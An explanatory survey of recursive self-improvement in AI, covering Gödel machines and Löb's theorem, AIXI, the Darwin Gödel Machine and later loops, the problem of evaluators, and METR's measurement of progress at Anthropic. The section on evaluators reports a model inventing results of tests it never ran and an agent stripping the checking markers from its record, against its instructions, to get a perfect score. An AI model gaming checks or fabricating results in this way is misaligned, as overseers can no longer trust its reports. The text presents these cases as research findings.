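Another difficulty arises when a machine considers a successor that will also act on proofs. Suppose the successor is faster but uses the same axioms. The machine cannot work out in advance everything the successor will prove, or it would have little need of a successor. It has to reason in general terms that the successor's actions will be good because the successor will take only actions it has proved to be good. This reasoning assumes that whatever the axioms prove is true, including theorems nobody has proved yet.

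Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules out that assumption. It applies to any formal system with enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. Such a system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. For example, if S is "0 = 1", then since S is false, the sentence amounts to "this system does not prove that 0 = 1", which means the system is consistent. Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A guarantee that everything the system proves is true would include this case, so no consistent system of this kind can prove one about itself.

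The obstacle affects even simple-looking improvements. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the searcher. But a faster searcher helps mainly by finding later rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are good. The lever example avoids this problem because its new program proves nothing further and the axioms limit what any alternative could earn. Schmidhuber is right that a proof of the required inequality would cover the effects of all later rewrites, but Löb's theorem makes such a proof hard to get.

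Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed the problem in 2013, and there are partial answers. One uses the fact that a stronger formal system can prove a weaker one trustworthy. A machine could start with 100 extra axioms, each stating that the system without it is trustworthy, and drop one at every rewrite. But each successor would be logically weaker than the last, and after 100 rewrites no extra axioms would be left. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed another answer in 2013, which replaces certainty with probability. They showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin of error, though not exactly. Their proof shows that such an assignment exists but gives no practical way to compute one.

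The most common response to the Löbian obstacle is to stop requiring proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical systems now rely on statistical estimates and tests, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is named after Schmidhuber's machine but judges its rewrites by benchmark results. People also change how they reason without first proving that the new way is sound. The obstacle is therefore a problem for machines that require proof, and it does not rule out self-improvement in general.

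### Steunebrink's attempt to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, tried to turn the design into working software. He and Schmidhuber published a paper on the attempt in 2012. He described the state of the project in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was collaborating on it.

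Steunebrink had written a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program can read and change its own code, its variables and the record of what it is currently doing. Reading this information can change it, so by default Sleight pauses a process while another inspects it. Sleight also divides all work into tiny blocks, which gives a program about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself on an ordinary desktop computer. A program can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the system.

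Steunebrink considered self-inspection solved, but the part that depends on proof was unfinished. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program could reason about them, and he listed Löb's theorem among the possible obstacles. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that contained the prover itself.

He wasn't too optimistic that anyone could program an "ultimate algorithm", start it and wait for a singularity. He was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program, and he thought people might have to teach and test such systems much as they raise children. Thirteen years later, Zhang and colleagues still described the Gödel machine as notoriously difficult to implement. Sleight showed that a program can have nearly complete access to itself, but that access isn't enough to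 identify which changes would help.

### AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can run

Schmidhuber compares the Gödel machine with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in the early 2000s. AIXI builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, now called Solomonoff induction. Researchers have since used this theory as a standard for evaluating language models.

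Solomonoff's method predicts what comes next by a weighted vote among all the programs that could have produced the data so far. A program of n bits has a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more. Suppose the data are 0101010101. One program, 20 bits long, prints "01" forever. Another, 30 bits long, prints these ten digits and then only ones. The first program predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, and the first has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. If the next digit is 1, the method discards the first program and continues with those that remain.

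AIXI adds actions and rewards. Each program now represents a possible environment, which takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI combines the programs' predictions into a weighted mixture and uses it to calculate the expected reward of every possible plan up to some horizon. It takes the first action of the best plan, adds the result to its history, and repeats the calculation.

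No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general procedure can determine which of them will produce another output and which will run forever without producing one. Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run in principle, AIXI(t,l), which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Before it acts, it has to check every proof up to a certain length to find programs that never overestimate their own future reward. It may then have to run up to 2^l programs for every action. If l is 100, which is about 12 characters of text, that is roughly 10^30 programs.

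A Gödel machine could start with AIXI(t,l) as its solver and replace it if it found a provably better one. AIXI itself does not improve, because its formula is fixed. It defines the best possible agent in one precise sense, but it provides no method for bringing a weaker agent closer to it.

### Hutter on whether intelligence can explode

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses AIXI to examine an assumption behind Good's argument, that there is room for intelligence to keep growing. He begins by separating intelligence from speed. He describes a society of simulated people whose computers get faster and faster. If their minds and surroundings speed up equally, the only change they will notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside will see the simulated society speed up until they can no longer follow it, and Hutter argues that its activity might eventually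 look to them like random noise. A speed explosion might therefore happen without anyone, inside or outside, seeing an intelligence explosion.

To say whether one has occurred, Hutter needs a measure of intelligence. He uses one that he developed with Shane Legg, which scores an agent π by how well it does across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, so simpler environments count for more. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled to keep Υ between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Intelligence on this measure therefore has an upper limit, which at first seems to rule out an intelligence explosion.

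Hutter illustrates the limit with games. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, perfect play would be easy to learn, and extra speed would not improve it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take an impractical amount of computing, so players could get closer to it without ever reaching it. Hutter also shows that whether intelligence appears to explode can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily to a maximum of 1, there is no explosion. If the same program is measured by 1/(1 − I), its score goes to infinity in a finite time, although its play is the same.

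The upper limit is little help in estimating how far machines could surpass people, because nobody knows where people fall on the scale. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but cannot rule it out. He adds that a tiny advantage in score might decide a competition between very capable agents.

He thinks this century may see a technological explosion that deserves the name "singularity". The scenario he considers most likely is a society of competing agents running on ever faster computers. He concludes that this would inevitably lead to a speed explosion, but not necessarily to an intelligence explosion. If an intelligence explosion does occur, it might end in a society of agents as close to AIXI as their computers allow.

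Hutter also finds an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms. This conflicts with the growth model's software explosion, in which efficiency can grow explosively without more chips. The disagreement is partly about terms, since the model strictly describes an explosion of research labour. But Hutter gives no calculation to support his view, and his measure cannot settle the question because it sets an upper limit without showing how quickly a real system could approach it.

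### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues return to the idea of a program that contains its own description, and argue that self-improvement can sustain itself once a program has one. They start from a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things have produced more complex descendants. Von Neumann thought that machines could do the same above a critical level of complexity. His self-reproducing machine had a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that described all three. The constructor followed the tape as instructions, and the copier duplicated it for the offspring.

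For an AI system, Zhang and colleagues replace copying with *introspection*, which they define as a program's ability to simulate its own operation. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist, provided that the simulation stops after a fixed number of steps. They then build a self-modifying program whose successor is

e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here e is the program's own code, f_T simulates it for at most T steps, and V evaluates the result. M uses that evaluation to change the code into a successor, e′, which can then repeat the process. The "introspection threshold" is a conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture.

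One of the paper's theorems shows that such a program can reach any source code in a finite number of rewrites. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that tries all possible strings in order, so the program would eventually produce a better version of itself, along with an enormous number of useless ones. Another theorem uses Rice's theorem to show that no evaluator can correctly judge every possible rewrite. The paper also shows that if the evaluator checks proofs and the modifier searches for them, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem then applies to it, and so do the limits on what it can prove.

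The theorem closest to the conjecture states that the self-describing structure is necessary for any finite program that can compute and carry out any edit to any part of itself without getting its code from outside. Such a program must contain a compact description of itself and something to interpret it. The theorem is valid, but its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, since a program that can reproduce all of its own code without outside help must already have the information needed to do so.

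The paper includes no new experiments. It bases its conclusion that language models have only "quasi-introspection" on a review of other studies, whose results conflict. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, tests of 21 models found no such privileged access to their own knowledge of language. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a language model has no established way to read and control its own weights, which would not fit in the text it can process at once.

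The claim that RSI depends on self-reference therefore holds for a self-contained program that must be able to edit every part of itself, but not for RSI in general. An AI could design and train a better network, then hand its work over to it, without any description of its own weights. The people who built the AI didn't need one either. It could also read its training code from a disk. Zhang and colleagues allow for this second case but say that such a system isn't autonomous, because it relies on outside support. This objection depends on how autonomy is defined and doesn't show that the gains would stop.

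Self-description isn't enough for self-improvement either. A quine describes itself completely but never improves, and programs in Sleight had almost unlimited access to their own workings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture does not guarantee better performance. They argue that current self-improvement loops level off because they lack a faithful self-model, but the studies they cite also fit a simpler explanation. Language models that revise their own reasoning without outside feedback often fail to correct their mistakes and sometimes make their answers worse, which suggests that they lack a reliable evaluator.

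## Programs that improve their own code and design new networks

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could rewrite itself only after finding a proof, and the proofs it needed were out of reach. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, the DGM, that relies on tests instead. It edits its own code, tries the edited version on a set of programming problems and records the score. The method imitates natural selection by trying variations without knowing beforehand which will work. Unlike Good's machine or the seed AI, the DGM exists and has produced results.

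### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The program starts as a single coding agent, which is a language model in a small scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other displays, creates or overwrites files. In the main experiment, the model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Its weights stayed fixed, so every improvement happened in the scaffold.

Each round has four steps:

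1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a problem it failed to solve, then describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The software tests the child on programming problems. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

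The choice of parent balances two aims, building on strong agents and trying neglected ones. Each agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of problems the agent solves, and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. This gives a change that looks unpromising time to lead to better agents. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

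After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in published Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to solve the Polyglot exercises.

The changes behind these gains were ordinary engineering. The first agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, and a descendant gained a tool that replaces a chosen passage. Later agents made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to pick the best. On SWE-bench, the run's best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but did worse than the best closed-source agents. Because the starting agent was deliberately simple, the run showed that a program could improve to a level human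 engineers had already reached, but not that it could go further.

The Polyglot scores also illustrate a problem with choosing agents by their test scores. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises that the software used to compare agents, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The highest scorer among dozens of agents on a small test is likely to have been lucky or to suit those particular exercises. The SWE-bench figure comes from a subset of that benchmark that the software also used to choose agents.

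### How much of the gain came from self-improvement

Yampolskiy's condition is that later versions of an RSI system must be better at improving it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues came close to testing this by having the starting agent make every edit, so that the agents being edited could improve but the editor could not. They also tried removing the archive, and always choosing the highest scorer as the parent. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50 exercises.

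| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points gained came without any improvement in the agent making the edits. The other 11 are the evidence for recursive self-improvement (RSI) in Yampolskiy's sense. A second sign of RSI is that 51.3% of the agents the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made the edits.

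The comparison isn't quite fair, because the full system cost more to run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that one SWE-bench run of it cost about $22,000, and it took about two weeks. A run with the fixed editor cost about $10,000. For the same money, the fixed editor could have tried about twice as many changes, although its gains had already begun to shrink. Chance is a smaller concern, because three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The ten-point gap there is probably real unless the fixed editor's results vary much more.

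The archive contributed more to the DGM's gains than self-improvement did. Without the archive, one bad edit handicapped every later agent, and almost all the gain disappeared. But the agents could not edit the human-written code for the archive, the rule for choosing parents, or the step in which o1 proposed improvements.

Tests with other models gave mixed results. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench, it scored 19.0% in the starting scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one, which shows that an improvement found with one model can greatly help its successor. On Polyglot, however, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of just over one point are weak support.

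The DGM's developers also acknowledge that the fixed model limits what the system can achieve, and suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training code and produce a new model. For now, the DGM is a good example of the loop that Ord expected to improve for a while and then stop. The run ended after 80 rounds, so nobody knows how much further it would have improved.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

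The DGM assumes that an agent that solves more programming problems will also be better at improving its own code. This is plausible, because editing a scaffold is a programming problem. But an agent could be excellent at fixing bugs in other people's projects and still make changes to itself that bring no improvement.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group at KAUST in Saudi Arabia published in 2025, drops this assumption. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, the machine rates an agent by how well its whole clade performs, so a mediocre agent with excellent descendants gets a high rating.

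A new agent has few descendants or none, so its clade's success rate is hard to estimate. The machine therefore keeps a range of plausible success rates for each clade, draws one rate at random from each range, and expands the agent with the highest draw. For example, a clade that has passed 12 tests out of 20 probably has a success rate near 60%. A clade that has passed two out of three could have almost any rate, so it will sometimes produce the highest draw, and its agent will be expanded.

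The KAUST group also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every agent's clade could do whatever Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. No real system knows these values, because most of the possible descendants will never exist. The theorem shows which quantity to estimate, but the machine's estimate depends on a benchmark, as the DGM's does.

*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses another limit of the DGM, which is that a fixed, handwritten procedure produces the instructions for each self-modification. A hyperagent can edit that procedure along with the rest of its code, so it can change how it looks for improvements as well as how it does its job. The design also extends to tasks other than programming, where doing the job well is little evidence of skill at editing code. This is closer to what Yampolskiy had in mind than the DGM is, but a loop that can edit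 its own improvement procedure can also make that procedure worse. To tell whether an edit helped, someone has to compare how much the old and new procedures achieve with the same budget.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) is among the latest work in this line. A related system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its scaffold while working on a problem instead of between tests. The changes are mostly to its tools, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

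### Loops that change the network or its training

Other loops work on a network's design, its training procedure or the code that runs it on chips, and could in principle raise the limit that a fixed model imposes.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better algorithms much as the DGM searches for better scaffolds. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function to score the result. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the highest-scoring programs become the starting points for further edits. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini itself. DeepMind reported that this cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

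That gain held at full scale, which is rare among these systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites AlphaEvolve as a system whose discoveries feed back into AI development. But the feedback was weak. A 100-day training run would finish one day sooner, and the resulting network would be no more capable.

ASI-Arch, released in July 2025, searched for new network designs based on linear attention. Attention lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles, but the summary loses information. ASI-Arch used language models to propose variants, write the code, train small networks and analyse the results.

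ASI-Arch's developers reported many designs that did better than the human-made ones they started from. The developers had chosen the family of designs, and they scored each design by combining its test results with a language model's opinion of it. The networks were also far smaller than the leading language models. Many proposed replacements for standard attention have looked good in small networks, so the results do not establish that any of these designs would improve a large network.

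Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop in March 2026. His autoresearch project has three main files. The first holds the fixed parts, such as the code that prepares the training data. The second, which an AI agent may edit, contains a small language model and the code that trains it. The third contains instructions for the agent and is the only file the user needs to write. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* describes most of the agent's work as mechanical: it changes one thing, trains the network, compares the result with the best so far, and keeps or undoes the change.

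Each autoresearch training run lasts five minutes on one graphics chip, and the network is scored on how well it predicts text it has not seen. The loop can try up to 12 ideas an hour. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, left autoresearch running overnight on his company's data. He said it ran 37 experiments and improved performance by 19%.

The five-minute limit makes experiments easy to compare, but it favors changes that help early in training. Autoresearch would discard designs that learn slowly at first but overtake their rivals after a week of training, and it would keep tricks that help only in the first few minutes. The loop has another weakness, which *Rehearse* (2026) calls the "confidence cliff". As successes accumulate, the agent becomes more committed to one line of ideas and worse at judging what to try next. *Rehearse* adds a step in which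 a judge compares several proposed changes with the results of similar past experiments, and only the most promising one goes on to training.

*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that worked on a much larger network, a Nemotron model from the chip company Nvidia with 30 billion weights. It automated post-training, which is everything done to a language model after pretraining. The system chose the mixture of data and the training settings, started the runs, read the test results and decided what to keep. It completed four rounds over several weeks without human involvement.

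The paper presents the result as the first public run of its kind at this scale, since earlier public demonstrations used networks of about 124 million weights. It does not claim that the system is the first to match human researchers. The same system also post-trained models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but there was no public human result to compare them with. Those runs therefore show that the loop can operate at that size, but not that it produces good models.

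Autoresearch and *A-Evolve-Training* also show that generation time depends on what a loop changes. Autoresearch finishes an experiment in five minutes, while *A-Evolve-Training* needed weeks for four rounds, which are too few to tell whether gains are growing or shrinking.

*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) suggests that automated post-training is still improving. In one comparison, it scored 35.66 on a weighted set of tests, while the best earlier automated system scored 31.91. But the agent used one language model, GLM-5.2, to train other, smaller ones, including a model with 1.7 billion weights, and the newly trained models did not take over the research. Autoresearch has the same limitation, because a network that has trained for five minutes cannot write code. Unless the improved model does the next round of research, every round relies on the same original model.

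### The evaluator problem

Each of these systems uses software to judge which changes count as improvements, without a person approving each one. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and concluded that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". The DGM uses a benchmark score as its signal, and autoresearch uses a small network's error after five minutes of training. If the signal is a poor substitute, even a loop that works as designed will keep changes that a person would reject.

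In one clear example, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to use the DGM to fix a problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. They had the scaffold insert special markers into the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool's output, and the agent lost points.

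One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by honest methods, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers from the record, against its instructions. The model still invented results, but with no markers to imitate, its inventions no longer set off the check. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that such cheating was more common when the agents could see the code.

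Another language model could judge the results and notice tricks that a simple check would miss, but making such a judge accurate can be difficult. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of attempts to improve one. Rewriting the judge's criteria in rounds two to five made no difference, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to produce its output. The paper concludes that a system under enough pressure to improve will learn to satisfy the judge if that is easier than doing the job. It recommends that fixed, mechanical checks have the final say, with the power to reject a change that the judge has approved.

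An agent can't use persuasion to pass a mechanical check, but one agent still got past the mechanical check for invented test results. A check must also be one the agent can't tamper with, and it must measure the right thing, which is usually the harder requirement to meet.

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far people can trust them, from formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, down to a model's opinion of its own work. In their survey, the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement used the most trustworthy evaluators. Self-improvement loops work well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and poorly elsewhere. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited because one person did the classification, the papers are a sample, and AI companies publish only part of their work. Language models are also especially good at mathematics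 and programming, so the evaluators may not fully explain this pattern.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) tries to determine whether a field develops a self-improvement loop because its models are good enough or because its results can be checked. More than two-thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed use checks that a machine can verify. After comparing 22 fields, it concludes that the deciding factor is whether results can be checked, not how good the models are. In five of the fields, models were already competent but no machine could check the results. The conclusion depends on how the paper classifies each field, and the paper notes that this could account for part of the pattern.

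An intelligence explosion would demand far more of an evaluator than these experiments have. A loop with a fixed test can improve a system only until the system masters the test, because after that a better version gets the same score. Someone then has to supply a harder test. A loop that writes its own tests can keep going, but it can also raise its score by making them easier. Chen and colleagues call the first kind of loop bounded self-refinement and the second open-ended RSI. Nearly all the research they found is of the first kind.

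Mathematics may offer a way out, since the supply of theorems is unlimited and a proof checker won't accept a false one. But a proof checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what to check as a separate problem from verification. They identify this choice of research direction as the main reason people are still involved, and a better verifier would not remove the need for it.

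Reports of self-improvement are also hard to interpret, because most measure the thing a loop produced instead of the loop. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) sets out a list of questions to ask about them, including these:

- Did the loop change the system that runs it, or a separate target?
- Does the main result come from the same tasks that the loop used to choose its changes?
- Was there a control, such as a loop that accepted changes at random?
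- How many times did the researchers run the whole loop from the start?

The DGM does fairly well by these standards. It changed its own scaffold, and its developers repeated the Polyglot run and tested the best agents on a benchmark the loop had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. Autoresearch doesn't meet the first standard because it improves a small network and leaves the agent unchanged.

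### Recursive Superintelligence and its critics

Some people who build such loops think it is misleading to call them self-improving. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to running coding agents in loops, argues that "the loop automates the typing, not the judgment". Someone still has to review what the agent produces, and a faster loop produces more to review. The guide mentions commentators who go further and call talk of self-improvement a "bait and switch", in which people hear about a system that improves itself but get faster programming under human control.

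This objection is too strong for the DGM, which accepted and rejected its own changes for two weeks without anyone reviewing each one. The objection does hold for the larger decisions, since Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose the benchmarks, designed the archive and decided when to stop. People also noticed that the agent with the perfect score had cheated.

The best-funded reply comes from Recursive Superintelligence, a company that emerged in May 2026 with a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, one of its main investors, puts the early funding at $650 million on its page *Recursive Superintelligence*. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) quoted the company's chief executive, Richard Socher, as saying, "AI is code, and AI can code." The argument is that if AI systems are programs and can write programs, nothing in principle stops them from writing their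 successors.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because writing code is only part of the research. A language model's ability is mostly in its weights, and the only known way to get better weights is to train a network and see how well it does. The code for a new design may take minutes to write and weeks to test. Socher's case therefore depends on whether AI can also do the rest of the research, which the company has begun to test.

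Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), published in June, describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result for cheating and uses it to choose the next experiment. It runs many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. The company reported record results on three benchmarks:

- **NanoChat autoresearch** is Karpathy's five-minute task. Several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had worked on it together, and their best network needed 0.9372 bits to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. Recursive's system reached 0.9109.
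- **The NanoGPT speedrun** is a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.
- **SOL-ExecBench** tests the speed of 235 small programs that run on graphics chips. The system raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is an estimate of the best the hardware allows.

These are real improvements over strong human work. To make the comparison fairer, Recursive removed minor cheats from the previous best NanoChat solution and ran that solution with ten different random starting points. In another test, its system started from a plain transformer and still reached 0.9344, slightly better than the community's result. Recursive acknowledges that this may not be independent discovery, because the system's language models may already have learned the techniques in training.

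The benchmarks suit the method unusually well because they have clear scores, quick experiments and tests that are hard to cheat, and Recursive says it chose them partly for that reason. But they involve small networks and short programs, so they do not show whether the same system could improve a leading language model. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect reports 153 automated attempts at a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with 18 models; some of the attempts lasted eight days. The company says it does not have "strong conviction" that methods developed in such a contest would scale or be useful in real training.

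The results also don't show a system improving itself. The research system worked on separate networks and programs, and the experiments did not make it better at research. In a talk with the same title as the company's post, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) similarly distinguishes genuinely self-improving research systems from short autoresearch runs.

Recursive's public claims are bolder. In July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud computing over several years. The announcement quotes Socher as saying that the system can "outperform years of human optimization" and that this advantage will compound as the loops run by themselves. The first claim is true of the speedrun in a narrow sense, since the system beat a record built up over two years by about 3%. Recursive has not shown that the advantage compounds, because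 it has published only one set of results from one system. Evidence of compounding would require results from at least one more system, built by the first and better at research on the same computing budget.

The same announcement quotes an Amazon executive, Jason Bennett, saying that self-improving AI creates a "compounding demand for compute", because every research loop generates the next experiment. That demand would benefit Amazon's cloud business, but it is a problem for the idea of an explosion driven by software alone, because the growth model assumes that AI can keep improving on a fixed supply of chips. If each round of research needs more experiments than the last, progress will depend on how fast people can build data centres.

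## Today's language models as the engine of their own development

Recursive Superintelligence tested its research system on networks that train in minutes. The largest AI companies use language models to help build far larger networks, the next generation of those same models. This suggests the simplest answer, that an architecture that could produce a singularity already exists. Companies would keep training large language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, and run many copies at once as agents that do AI research. If the present design has limits, the agents would find a design that overcomes them.

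The strong claim is that language models built on the transformer can reach superhuman intelligence with more training. A weaker claim is that they can become good enough at research to discover their own replacement. The weaker claim is easier to believe and harder to refute. Critics often cite things that language models do badly, such as learning lastingly from experience, but these weaknesses count against the weaker claim only if AI research requires the missing abilities, whereas they count against the strong claim regardless.

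The plan has some chance because much of AI research is programming, and an experiment usually produces a numerical result. For example, a company can ask a model to speed up a training program and reward it according to the measured speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were close to the highest the benchmark could measure. A system must be able to reproduce research before it can do its own, but in a reproduction someone else has already chosen the question and found the answer.

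Language-model agents are also appealing because they can be copied. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, while a company can run as many copies of an agent as its chips allow. However, identical copies may share the same blind spots.

### One round of model development

Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the computers and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Companies differ in the details, but a round goes roughly like this:

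1. People decide which weaknesses of the current model matter most and which ideas deserve computing time. Agents can suggest ideas, but people set the priorities.
2. Agents write the code for a change, train small networks with and without it, fix the errors and report the results. AI saves a great deal of time here.
3. Researchers repeat the promising experiments at larger sizes, since many gains disappear in bigger networks. Agents still do much of the programming, but every test now has to wait for chips.
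4. The company commits to a design and a mixture of data, then pretrains the new network on a large cluster of chips, often for months.
5. Reinforcement learning follows. Agents can help by writing new tasks, along with the programs that check the answers.
6. People and software test the finished model. Once staff start using it, it can help with the next round.

The fourth and fifth steps set a minimum time for each generation. Agents can make a training run more efficient or catch a fault before it wastes a week, but the new model can't do any research until the run has produced it.

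The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic had trained but not released. The first finished training in July 2026, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. These dates don't establish a generation time of a month or two, because training runs can overlap. If each run takes four months and a company starts one every six weeks, a new model appears every six weeks, but anything the first model discovers can affect only a run that hasn't started yet, which will finish at least four months later.

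A company can also give an existing network more reinforcement learning instead of pretraining a new one. That takes less time and probably changes less. Anthropic has not said publicly how it made these three models, so outsiders can't work out how long its feedback loop takes.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the speed of this process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

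Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes the assessment at length, lists what the team could examine: test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, the volume of code, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

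To measure progress, the team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI devised to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The index is useful because a single benchmark stops being informative once models master it. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

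score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. A fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores. If a is 1, a model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. The next four points of capability raise the score to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The last point represents as much progress as the first but raises the score by only three percentage points, so a few faulty test questions could hide it.

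Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as in the two years before it, as Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report. The figure changes with the method:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
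|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| Range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |

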